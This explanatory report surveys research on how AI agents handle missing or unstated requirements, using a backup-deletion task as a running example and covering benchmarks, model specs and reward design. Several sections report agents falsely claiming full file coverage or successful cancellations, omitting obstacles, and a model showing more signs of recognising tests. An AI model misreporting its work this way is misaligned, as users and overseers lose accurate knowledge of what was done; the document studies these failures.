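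Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and the table gives the percentage that agents missed.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed (%) |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4 |
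| Skipped files without mentioning it | 42.0 |
| Skipped files but claimed full coverage | 58.2 |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8 |

The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in a job whose defects were hard to find. Their readers at least knew not to rely on the review, but somebody still has to read the skipped files.

The measure was lenient, since an agent that had seen one line of each file could claim a full review without counting as misleading. Agents read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs in which they opened every file. An agent should therefore report which files it read in full and which it only searched. Smyth and colleagues designed large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work.

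### Sample reports for the backup task

Each of these reports begins with what the agent changed, because the engineer needs to know that first.

- *Declining:* "I haven't deleted anything. All the old backups on this server belong to clients whose contracts I can't open, and deletions here are permanent. Someone with access to the contracts should take this over."
- *Waiting:* "I haven't deleted anything yet. At 2 p.m. I asked the account managers whether they had agreed to keep any of the backups on the attached list. If they haven't replied by 8 p.m., I'll move enough files to cheaper storage for tonight's backup to run. I won't delete any client's files without an answer."
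- *Delivering a part:* "I cleared the test server, which freed 2 terabytes. That is enough for tonight. I left the backups of 40 former clients alone because their rows in the deletion schedule are blank. They take up 7 terabytes."
- *Delivering a proposal:* "I haven't deleted anything. The attached list shows 180 backups that I suggest deleting, with the client, date and size of each. I found no retention term for them in the legal register. The legal department needs to approve the list before I start."
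- *Finishing with stated limits:* "I moved 180 backups to cheaper storage, which freed the space you asked for. I took 'old' to mean more than a year old. I checked the legal register, but it has no entries for seven of these clients. I can move everything back until Friday."

The last report would be much less acceptable if the agent had deleted the files, because the engineer would learn about the seven clients too late to protect their data.

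### How auditors report incomplete evidence

Auditors give opinions on whether a company's accounts are fairly presented, and they have long had to do so without being able to check everything. International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out what to do when some of the evidence is unavailable, for instance because a fire destroyed the records.

1. The auditor tries to get the evidence another way. If that works, there is no limitation to report. If the company's managers are withholding the evidence, the auditor asks them to stop.
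2. If evidence is still missing, the auditor judges whether undetected errors could be material, meaning large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.
3. If they could be material but would affect only certain items, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. It states that the accounts are fairly presented "except for the possible effects" of a gap that the report describes.
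4. If they could be both material and pervasive, for example because they might affect most of the accounts, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion. This states that the auditor expresses no opinion and explains why.

An agent could follow much the same steps. If the register has no entries for seven clients, it would ask their account managers. If the managers don't know, it could give the equivalent of a qualified opinion: "The register has no entries for these seven clients. I found no retention terms for the others." If it can't open the register at all, it should say that it doesn't know whether any of the backups are under contract.

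Auditors also ask managers to confirm in writing that they have handed over all relevant information. Under a related standard, ISA 580, this confirmation is necessary but not sufficient evidence. An agent should treat the engineer's "there's nothing else" with similar caution.

The comparison with an auditor fails when the agent doesn't know what it is missing. Accounting rules describe what accounts must contain, so an auditor can usually identify the missing evidence and name it in the opinion. The agent has no such description of the backup task, and it can't write an exception for a kind of rule it has never considered. If its report lists seven exceptions, readers may even assume that everything else is safe.

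Auditors also have to be independent of the company they examine. An agent reports on its own work, more like the company's managers, and the false claims in Smyth and colleagues' study are a good reason for someone else to check its report. An auditor can disclaim an opinion afterwards because the report doesn't alter the transactions it covers. An agent may take permanent actions, such as deleting files, and has to state the limits before it takes them.

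The auditing rules are too strict for agents in one respect. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole generally can't give a clean opinion on one part in the same report, because readers might take it as reassurance about the rest. But an agent that can't open any contracts can still usefully report that the test server contains no client data.

### How well models admit that they can't answer

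*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much medicine to give when the prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram. The owner doesn't mention the dog's weight, so a model that answers with a dose has made up the weight.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without that training. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but failed to say when a problem was unsolvable. Letting the models reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions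 but generally worse at abstaining. A carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) did help models abstain.

These models are old, and the benchmark defines abstention broadly enough to include saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, adding caveats and answering only part of a question. It therefore can't show whether a model would choose the right one of the five outcomes. Most of the missing facts are also values, like the dog's weight, whose absence a model has a fair chance of noticing.

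Newer tests examine what agents do when they can't complete a task. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps. In 102 of them, the agent can't do what the user originally asked. For example, the user asks the agent to forward an announcement to an email address that doesn't exist, and the app returns an error. The agent has to explain the problem, get the correct address and forward the message.

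The best agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and worked by writing code, succeeded in 61.8% of these tasks. Each task came in three variations, and both agents got all three right in only 15 of 34 cases. The results depend heavily on the harness. When the same two models called the apps' functions directly, their success rates fell to 25.5% and 28.4%. To succeed, an agent had to admit the problem and then complete the revised task. Common errors included making up the missing information and asking for help without explaining what was blocking the agent.

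Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with a simulated user who refused to reveal anything. It completed 12.8% of the 516 tasks, compared with 78.1% when it had the information from the start. This resembles the case where nobody knows the missing information, but the score counts only completed tasks, so an agent that stopped and explained the problem would have scored no better than one that guessed wrongly.

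*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) includes cases where stopping is the correct result. Agents book things such as flights and babysitters for a simulated user, and in 12% of the situations tested, no option meets the user's requirements within the budget. The user's standing instructions then require the agent to book nothing and say so. Liu gives no separate score for these cases. Overall success ranged from 2% to 82% across 17 models. Under the benchmark's rules, an agent that declined every request and said so would have scored about 12%, higher than three of the models.

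Declining is easier when the user has stated the rule in advance. SovereignPA-Bench doesn't test whether an agent would decline because of an unstated rule, which is harder to measure.

### Reports that leave out obstacles

Liu also tested whether agents reported failure honestly by asking them to cancel a subscription on a site that put special offers, an option to pause and an exit survey in their way. The agents failed to cancel in 440 of these runs, and in 184 of those they told the user that they had succeeded, which would leave the user paying for a service they thought was cancelled. One very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, accounted for 108 of the false reports, while nine of the 17 models cancelled every time.

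The strongest models also sometimes fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its November 2026 announcement of two new models, reports that they did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, though they scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. Adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

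This suggests that the models can report obstacles but don't always do so by default. A company that runs the same models in another harness may need to add similar instructions. The tests may also understate the problem. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the new Astra model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If it reports obstacles more carefully during tests, it will omit them more often in real work.

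Training hasn't solved the problem either. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reduced false claims by an earlier model, o3, by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. This may be because the reviews were tedious rather than impossible, and learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of one it could have finished.

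### Generic and specific warnings

A company could add "AI can make mistakes, so check the results" to every report. Critics object that such disclaimers make the user responsible for finding the mistakes without indicating where to look, and that people soon stop reading them.

The objection is sound for a warning that never changes. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a mistake after the warning = odds before × P(warning | mistake) / P(warning | no mistake).

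If the warning appears on every report, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. "The register has no entries for these seven clients" is more useful because it appears only when entries are missing, and it names the clients whose contracts someone should look for.

An agent can also shift responsibility with specific warnings. It could list thirty assumptions so that the list covers almost any later failure, and a busy engineer would probably read none of them. She may also be unable to do anything about the seven clients if only the legal department can find their contracts. Smyth and colleagues measured what agents reported but not whether readers acted on it, so the case for specific warnings rests more on reasoning than on experiments.

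An agent should mention a limit only if it might change what the reader does and the agent couldn't reasonably have removed it. If the agent had access to the legal register, for example, it should have opened it instead of reporting that it didn't. The missing entries meet both conditions, so the agent should put them near the top of the report and tell the legal department about them as well as the engineer. Minor assumptions can go in an attached log, in case somebody later has to work out what happened.

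## Building an agent that handles missing requirements

The engineer didn't tell the agent to read the contract register or to leave seven clients' backups alone. If the agent does these things anyway, it is because somebody built it to. A developer can build in this behavior by writing general rules for the model, changing the harness, training the model differently or supplying standing information about the company.

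### Written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they want their models to follow, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude.

OpenAI released the latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company writes that models should use good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. Models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and follow relevant professional norms. Following those norms could protect the client, since a careful administrator would ask about retention periods before deleting backups.

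Earlier versions deal with agents more concretely. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two principles for agents that the company added in September 2025:

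- An agent should stay within a scope that the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, like a consultant with a scope of work.
- It should minimize and disclose irreversible actions, and prefer steps that it can undo.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec probably hasn't changed much on how to handle missing requirements. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

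Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, takes much the same position. Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, respect standards the user wouldn't think to mention, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It should not check in more often than a simple task requires. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, and the best time to pause is just before a destructive action.

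The two documents differ more in method than in aims. OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. An early-2025 version of its document made stating assumptions and asking questions a "guideline". This is the lowest level, and context alone can override it. A developer who tells the agent to finish without interruptions may therefore switch off most of its questions. Anthropic also ranks the parties that Claude works for, but it relies more on explaining its reasons and leaving Claude to weigh them.

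Neither company sets a threshold for when a question is appropriate or an ambiguity is genuine, so a model still has to judge for itself. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

The rules about asking don't help when the agent doesn't know a requirement is missing, but the rules about irreversible actions can, since the agent still knows that a deletion is permanent. Anthropic's constitution goes further by telling Claude not to take high-stakes autonomous actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. In the backup task, this works only if Claude considers what both the engineer and the account manager would say.

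A published rule also doesn't guarantee that models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. OpenAI reports 72% compliance for GPT-4o and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on its own tests. These tests cover the whole document, including tone and personality, so a model could score well and still ask too few questions.

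### Question tools and planning modes

An agent can't ask the user questions during a task unless the harness lets it. Claude Code has a tool for this, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. The harness also affects how often a model asks. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

Giving an agent a tool for asking questions may do little on its own. For HiL-Bench, Scale Labs used a language model to classify agents' failures with and without such a tool. The GPT models failed in much the same way in both conditions because they rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Without the tool, it did this in nine of the 20 database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. With the tool, it did so in eight of 20.

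Gemini 3.1 Pro changed more. Its tool-use failures fell from 50 to 17. Among them, wrong tool calls fell from 19 to 14, and cases where it never made the decisive call fell from 28 to 3. The researchers describe this as moving from stalling to acting, mostly incorrectly, because wrong calls rose from 38% to 82% of the failures. But since the number of wrong calls fell, the tool seems to have led Gemini to make the decisive call more often without adding wrong ones.

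*Ask or Assume?* (March 2026) tested using a separate agent to notice missing information in incomplete versions of bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks. The usual single agent, which both looks for gaps and writes the code, solved 61.2% of the tasks. Two agents that split these jobs solved 69.4%.

This division makes sense because an agent in the middle of a repair can continue by making almost any plausible assumption, while an agent that only looks for gaps has no reason to assume an answer and move on. However, the result comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in one harness, and the shortened reports had visible gaps for the checking agent to find. A second agent also adds computation and another set of prompts, either of which could explain part of the gain. In the backup task, a checking agent would still need something like obstacle analysis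 to find the contract.

Planning modes separate the work by time instead. The agent first reads files and writes a plan, and makes changes only after the user approves it. As with the list of files in the backup task, the plan has to reach someone who knows the rules. A planning mode also doesn't stop the agent from opening a file it should leave alone.

### Why rewarding finished tasks favours guessing

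Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if the result passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. On average, a guess about the missing information then earns its chance of being right. If nobody answers questions during training, stopping to ask earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of success scores higher on average than asking.

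A penalty for wrong results changes this. If a wrong result costs *w*, guessing beats stopping only when

g − (1 − g)w > 0, which means g > w / (1 + w).

With a penalty of 1, the agent should guess only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 9, it needs to be more than 90% sure.

The penalty has no effect if the test can't detect the mistake. A test for the backup task might check that the disk has enough free space and that no file less than a year old has disappeared. An agent could delete the protected client's old backups and still pass, so training would reinforce that mistake as strongly as a correct result.

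Training only on complete instructions causes a similar problem. If every task includes everything the agent needs, a question can only waste time, so the agent learns not to ask.

### Rewarding well-aimed questions

Elfeki and colleagues tried rewarding a model directly for the questions it asked. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 HiL-Bench tasks and tested it on 30 others. They did this separately for database and software tasks.

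The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a planted gap, and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated a gap it had already resolved. At the end, it also earned the share of the task's gaps that it had found. For a task with four gaps:

| What the model does | Reward for questions | Reward for coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds two gaps with two questions | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
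| Finds all four gaps with four questions | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Finds all four gaps with 16 questions | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 | 1 | 1 |

The formula doesn't reward finishing the task. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap adds 0.55 in total, and a question that finds none subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the chance of finding a new gap is more than about 15%. This threshold is the same whether a wrong guess would misname a column or destroy a database.

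The table shows the results in per cent. The benchmark's Ask-F1 score combines how many questions were relevant and how many gaps they resolved. The before-and-after figures and those for the model trained only on the other kind of task come from a chart in *HiL-Bench*.

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Ask-F1, trained on the other kind | Pass@3 before | Pass@3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
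| Databases | 18 | 46 | 30 | 11 | 24 |
| Software | 4 | 21 | 12 | 1 | 7 |

The trained model resolved more of the gaps and completed more tasks, although its training did not reward completion. This is good evidence that poor questions had limited how many tasks it completed. However, the gains in completed tasks were small in absolute terms, at about four more of the 30 database test tasks and two more of the 30 software test tasks.

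Elfeki and colleagues consider the transfer between domains their most important finding. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than learning facts about databases. That may be right, but the two sets of tasks also share a question tool, the same three kinds of gap and the same simulated colleague. Part of the transfer could come from learning to use the tool more often and to phrase questions in a way the simulated colleague accepts. A test with a different question tool and real people would help separate the two explanations.

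Every training task contained at least three gaps, so the model also never practised leaving a complete instruction alone.

### How CIGAsk rewards questions

CIGAsk, a training method from September 2026, also trains on complete requests. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) applied it to models that answer questions, many of them about company accounts. One question asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" without specifying a year, although the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019.

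1. *The model makes five attempts.* In each, it can reason, ask up to three clarifying questions, and answer. GPT-4o plays the user and knows which year the user meant.
2. *A frozen copy of the model scores each reply from the user.* The copy estimates how likely the correct final answer is, first with the user's reply in the conversation and then with the reply removed. The credit for the question is

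   credit = 0.3 × [log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)].

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the difference in logarithms is about 1.1 and the credit is 0.33. The difference is limited to between −0.5 and 2, so one reply can't dominate the score.
3. *A bonus depends on whether the question needed clarifying.* The training data label each question as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking for clarification of an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for not asking. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question and gets no bonus for answering one directly.
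4. *The final answer earns a score from 0 to 1* for how well its words match the correct answer.
5. *The training compares the five attempts* and makes the behavior in the better ones more likely. It keeps the credit from step 2 attached to the clarifying question that earned it.

The second step distinguishes useful questions from merely polite ones. In the carryforward example, an untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user only repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and answered correctly.

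The copy has to stay frozen because otherwise the model would score its own questions by a standard that changes as it learns. When the current model did the scoring instead, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

This table gives results for the model with 7 billion parameters on 1,952 questions about company accounts.

| Version of the model | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous questions (%) | Asked about clear questions (%) |
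|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer directly | 0.312 | 0 | 0 |
| Told always to ask first | 0.177 | 100 | 100 |
| Free to ask or answer | 0.481 | 33 | 41 |
| Trained on sample conversations | 0.581 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewarded only for the final answer | 0.683 | 9 | 4 |
| Final answer and credit for replies | 0.736 | 17 | 4 |
| Final answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76 | 17 |
| CIGAsk, all three rewards | 0.795 | 87 | 26 |

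The model rewarded only for its final answer rarely asked questions, even though the user would have told it what it needed. This supports the argument about guessing, but that argument can't fully explain the result, because asking would often have raised the score. The model started from a version that never asked questions, so during training it may rarely have asked one and been rewarded for it.

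CIGAsk also asks for clarification too often. About 16% of the questions in this data set are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same proportion, CIGAsk asked for clarification on roughly 270 ambiguous questions and 430 clear ones, so about three out of five of its interruptions were unnecessary. The method did much better with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous questions and only 3% of the clear ones.

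When trained separately on general-knowledge questions, most of them ambiguous, CIGAsk got 51.1% exactly right, compared with 10.9% for the model trained only on sample conversations. The version trained on accounts kept its ability to answer ordinary trivia questions and asked for clarification on fewer than 10% of them.

The method depends on users who answer accurately. When GPT-4o was replaced with a small model that often misstated what the user meant, the answer score fell to 0.677 and the trained model asked about only 46% of the ambiguous questions. The small model's reply matched the user's meaning in one of the eight cases checked. An engineer who is confidently wrong about retention rules could have a similar effect on an agent that learns from her replies. The published scores also come from a single training run for each setting, on models much smaller than the leading ones.

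### Training for rules that nobody has labelled

Both experiments train a model on gaps that someone had already identified. CIGAsk needs a label for each question and a known correct answer. HiL-Bench needs a list of gaps, and its rules exclude any requirement that "no reasonable engineer would even think to consider". HiL-Bench's simulated colleague also rejects broad questions, and CIGAsk's simulated user is told to push back on vague ones. A model trained this way may learn not to ask scoping questions such as "Who else relies on these backups?"

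Credit in CIGAsk can work differently. If a scoping question led someone to mention the contract, the agent would become far more likely to keep the backups, which is the correct action, and the question would earn a large credit. But a question about whom to ask might earn almost nothing. The engineer's reply, "the account managers", leads the agent to the person who knows, but it doesn't yet make any particular action more likely. A developer would have to pass some of the credit for the account manager's answer back to the earlier question.

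Training for unknown unknowns would therefore need tasks with several simulated colleagues, each of whom knows different rules and forgets some of them. Some tasks should have no hidden rule, so that the agent also learns when to stop looking. The final score should count broken rules as well as finished work. Neither experiment did this. The developer would still have to invent the hidden rules, so at best the agent would learn a habit of checking that carries over to rules outside the training set. The transfer between database and software tasks in HiL-Bench is mildly encouraging, but both have the same three kinds of gaps.

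### Standing information

A company can also tell the agent its rules before any task begins. Many coding agents read a file of project instructions at the start of each session. Others store a user's preferences or receive the organization's policies through the harness.

Standing instructions may be the most direct remedy for a requirement like the seven-year contract. If the legal department adds "Check the retention register before deleting any client's data" to them, the agent learns of the requirement without having to suspect it exists, and the engineer doesn't have to know about it either. Standing instructions don't help with requirements nobody has thought of, such as the old file that Sunday's restore test needs.

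Where the company puts the rule affects how much authority it has. Under the 2025 Model Spec, instructions from a developer override those from a user, so an engineer's request to delete old backups would not cancel a retention rule in the developer's instructions. A note that the agent finds in a backup folder has no authority by default, because it counts as text from a tool. This default protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. An update in October 2025 clarified that a model may sometimes treat such text as having implicit authority, if that fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Following a note marked "keep until 2031" should easily meet these conditions because it leaves the files unchanged, but following one marked "delete everything here" should not.

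An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in the right place. The agent at PocketOS guessed despite standing instructions not to. Rules can also drop out of a long conversation. The 2025 Model Spec notes that when a conversation grows too long for the model, ChatGPT keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and users may not know what was cut. A constraint that applies to a week's work is therefore safer in a file that the harness reloads than in a single message from the engineer at the start.

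Stored information also goes out of date. Suppose each rule in a file has a 2% chance of changing in any month. A given rule then has about a 78% chance (0.98¹²) of still being right after one year, and 62% after two. In a file of 30 rules that nobody updates, about six or seven would be wrong after the first year. Preferences that an agent infers from past behavior may be wrong from the start. If the engineer once approved deleting a client's backups because the client had closed its account, the agent might remember only that she approves of deleting backups.

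Outdated permissions are more dangerous than outdated prohibitions, because they can lead to a wrongful action, such as a deletion, that is harder to notice and repair than a refusal. So permissions should expire unless someone renews them, while prohibitions should stay until their owner removes them. Each rule also needs an owner, a date and a reason, so that the agent can ask the right person when a rule looks wrong.

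A detailed file may also make the agent overconfident. In iPrefBench, a model with the user's full history asked about fewer of the details that only the user knew. An agent with three pages of backup rules might assume the rules are complete. The file should therefore state how complete it is and name someone who can answer questions about what it leaves out.

For the most serious constraints, the company can build the check into the deletion tool. The tool would look up each client in the legal register at the moment of deletion and block the deletion if it found a retention term or no entry. The agent wouldn't have to remember the rule, notice a gap or ask a good question, and there would be no second copy of the rule to go out of date. Someone would still have to maintain the register.

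## Testing how well an agent handles missing requirements

A register check in the deletion tool enforces only retention terms, so before the company gives the agent access to its live servers, it should test how the agent handles requirements that its tools and instructions don't cover. Which agent does best in such a test depends on what the company measures.

### Why measures disagree

Suppose the company gives three agents the same ten tasks. Five are fully specified, and the other five each lack one fact. All three agents finish all ten tasks.

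- Agent A never asks a question. It gets the five complete tasks right and guesses correctly on two of the others.
- Agent B asks one question on every task and gets all ten right. Five of its questions were unnecessary.
- Agent C asks one question on each of four incomplete tasks. It guesses wrongly on the fifth, so it gets nine right.

Half of B's questions were relevant, and they covered all five gaps, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. All of C's questions were relevant, and they covered four of the five gaps, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.89. Pu and colleagues introduced another measure, gain per question, with LHAW. It divides the improvement over not asking by the number of questions, which gives (10 − 7) / 10 = 0.30 for B and (9 − 7) / 4 = 0.50 for C.

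| Agent | Finished (%) | Right (%) | Questions | Ask-F1 | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 | – |
| B | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The completion rate shows whether an agent can do this kind of work, but it doesn't distinguish these three agents. The share of right results matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. Ask-F1 is useful to a developer who is trying to improve an agent's questions and already knows which requirements are missing. Gain per question is useful to a company whose staff have little time to answer questions, but it doesn't account for the mistakes that remain. For example, an agent that asked a single good question and got eight tasks right would score 1.0, twice C's score.

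A company can choose among the agents directly if it can estimate the cost of a question, *c*, and of a wrong result, *L*. On these ten tasks, A costs 3*L*, B costs 10*c* and C costs *L* + 4*c*. A is cheapest if a wrong result costs less than two questions, C if it costs between two and six, and B if it costs more. For the backup task, B is clearly the best choice, although C scores best on both measures that count questions.

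In real tests, the score for a model's questions can also disagree with the share of its programs that are correct. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that drafts possible questions about a programming task, writes programs for two plausible answers to each, and keeps only the questions for which the programs behave differently. With GPT-5.5, simply letting the model ask gave an F1 score of 24% for its questions, and the method raised this to 42%. The share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. An older method, ClarifyGPT, had the lowest F1 score of the four methods tested, but 64.0% of its programs were correct. The model may often have guessed the facts it didn't ask about.

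### Two tests on programming tasks

Most tests start with a complete task that has a known right answer. Researchers then delete information or add a vague phrase or a contradiction. In a good test, they also check that agents need the missing or unclear information to succeed. For HiL-Bench, Scale Labs kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking questions, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

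Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, used deletion alone. They removed one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming puzzles and wrote one question and one answer for each gap. They tested five models, all now old. Three of the models found two thirds of the gaps about units and all of those about numerical precision, but none found more than 12.5% of the gaps about how to compare items or break ties. On tasks with two gaps, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. The newer models in the CONTRA study still missed most gaps when left to decide whether to ask. GPT-5.5 asked about 15% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 32%.

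However, some of these deletions leave no real gap. The ClarifyCodeBench paper analyses three failures in detail, and in two of them the remaining text still determines the right answer. One puzzle concerns a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 commands, each of which adds or removes a card. The researchers deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has a card to remove, but a stack that starts with 100 cards can't run out before the last command anyway. The model failed because its program started with an empty stack, which contradicts the first sentence of the puzzle. In the other case, they deleted an example of a shortest palindrome (a string that reads the same in both directions), but the instruction still asked for the shortest one. Both failures look more like overlooking a stated requirement than failing to ask about a missing one, though two examples can't show how common the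 problem is.

The benchmark's main score for questions also has a loophole. It rewards early questions by comparing the model's questions with an ideal series no longer than the model's own, so a model that asks about one of three gaps and then stops gets full marks. The researchers use a separate score for the number of rounds, which would catch this.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains three incomplete versions of each of 750 programming problems. One omits the goal, one omits some technical requirements, and one replaces a precise term with a vague one. The benchmark's most useful addition is scoring an agent's first reply separately from a whole conversation. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, covered 83% of the key points in its first reply but only 38% in the conversation test, where it came last of 11 agents.

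ClarEval also shows why speed is a poor measure on its own. Aider took fewer turns on average than Claude Opus 4.1 to recover a missing requirement (1.6 versus 1.9), but it recovered only 40% of the missing requirements, while Claude recovered 93%. The average leaves out requirements the agent never recovered, so an agent can look fast by finding only the easy ones.

### What the test's author already knows

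Test designers can only delete or plant requirements they know about. AM-Bench counts a run as successful only if the agent also followed rules missing from its instructions, but Huang and colleagues had to write those rules themselves. A designer could build a test around the seven-year contract, but not around the old file if nobody has noticed that Sunday's restore test needs it.

Authors also tend to choose facts with one clear answer, because a program has to mark the result. HiL-Bench requires every gap to have such an answer. Real requirements can lack one. For example, the account manager and the legal department might disagree about whether the seven-year term covers a client's test data. An agent that reported the disagreement would be more useful than one that picked a side.

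Scoring an agent against a single correct result can also misjudge ordinary work. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A program marked a conversation as successful only if the database ended up in the expected state. The people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. This disagreement is too large to ignore, even though the people may sometimes have been wrong because they couldn't see the database, and some of the tasks in this version of τ-bench had errors.

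### Simulated users who always have the answer

In most of these tests, a language model plays the user and has the missing facts in its instructions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tell it, "You know what you meant". A real user may not know the missing facts, for example an engineer who has never read the contract.

Simulated users differ in how they respond when their instructions don't contain the answer to an agent's question. In HiL-Bench, the user replies "irrelevant question". In LHAW, the user tells the agent to use its best judgement. The user in *ABISS* (2026), a test of database queries, states no preference, and Deng and colleagues' user says it doesn't remember. In ClarifyCodeBench, the user replies that no ambiguity exists on that point, which could be false. For example, if whoever wrote a backup test hadn't thought of contracts, an agent that asked about them would be told there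 was nothing to clarify.

Even the better replies from simulated users seldom test how an agent handles a user who doesn't know something that matters. If a fact is missing from the simulated user's instructions, the person who wrote the task probably didn't count it in the score either.

Broad questions cause a different problem. Deng and colleagues found that a cooperative simulated user revealed the next fact when asked, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" During training, the agent learned to keep asking such vague questions, so Deng and colleagues switched to a stricter user. Strict simulated users are one reason few tests cover scoping questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses a less strict simulated user, which deflects open-ended questions but answers questions about a topic, such as a particular item,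 even if they don't name the exact detail.

Simulated users can follow their instructions reliably, but this takes careful design. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, human reviewers found no violations in 97 of 100 conversations, and Chen and colleagues found only four wrong replies out of 312. But the MultiVerse paper cites an earlier check of τ-bench's simulated user that found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations.

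A simulated user that makes no errors may still be easier to work with than a person. Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 people with 31 simulated users, using the same agent and tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users gave more information at the start and complained less when the agent made a mistake. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

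### Testing for requirements that nobody planted

A test can avoid relying on its author's knowledge by using documents with real gaps. *SLR-Eval* (2026) uses 58 design proposals for large open-source projects such as Linux and Python. Before developers build a major feature, its designer posts a proposal and experts criticise it in public. These discussions average 94 comments from 15 reviewers. The agent gets the original proposal, the project's code and older proposals, but not the discussion. It has to find the proposal's faults and suggest changes.

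One proposal was for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers. It allowed an application's programs to be divided into groups that start together, but didn't specify whether one group could start if another couldn't. The reviewers noticed that this rule was missing. It was missing because the designer had left it out, not because a researcher had deleted it.

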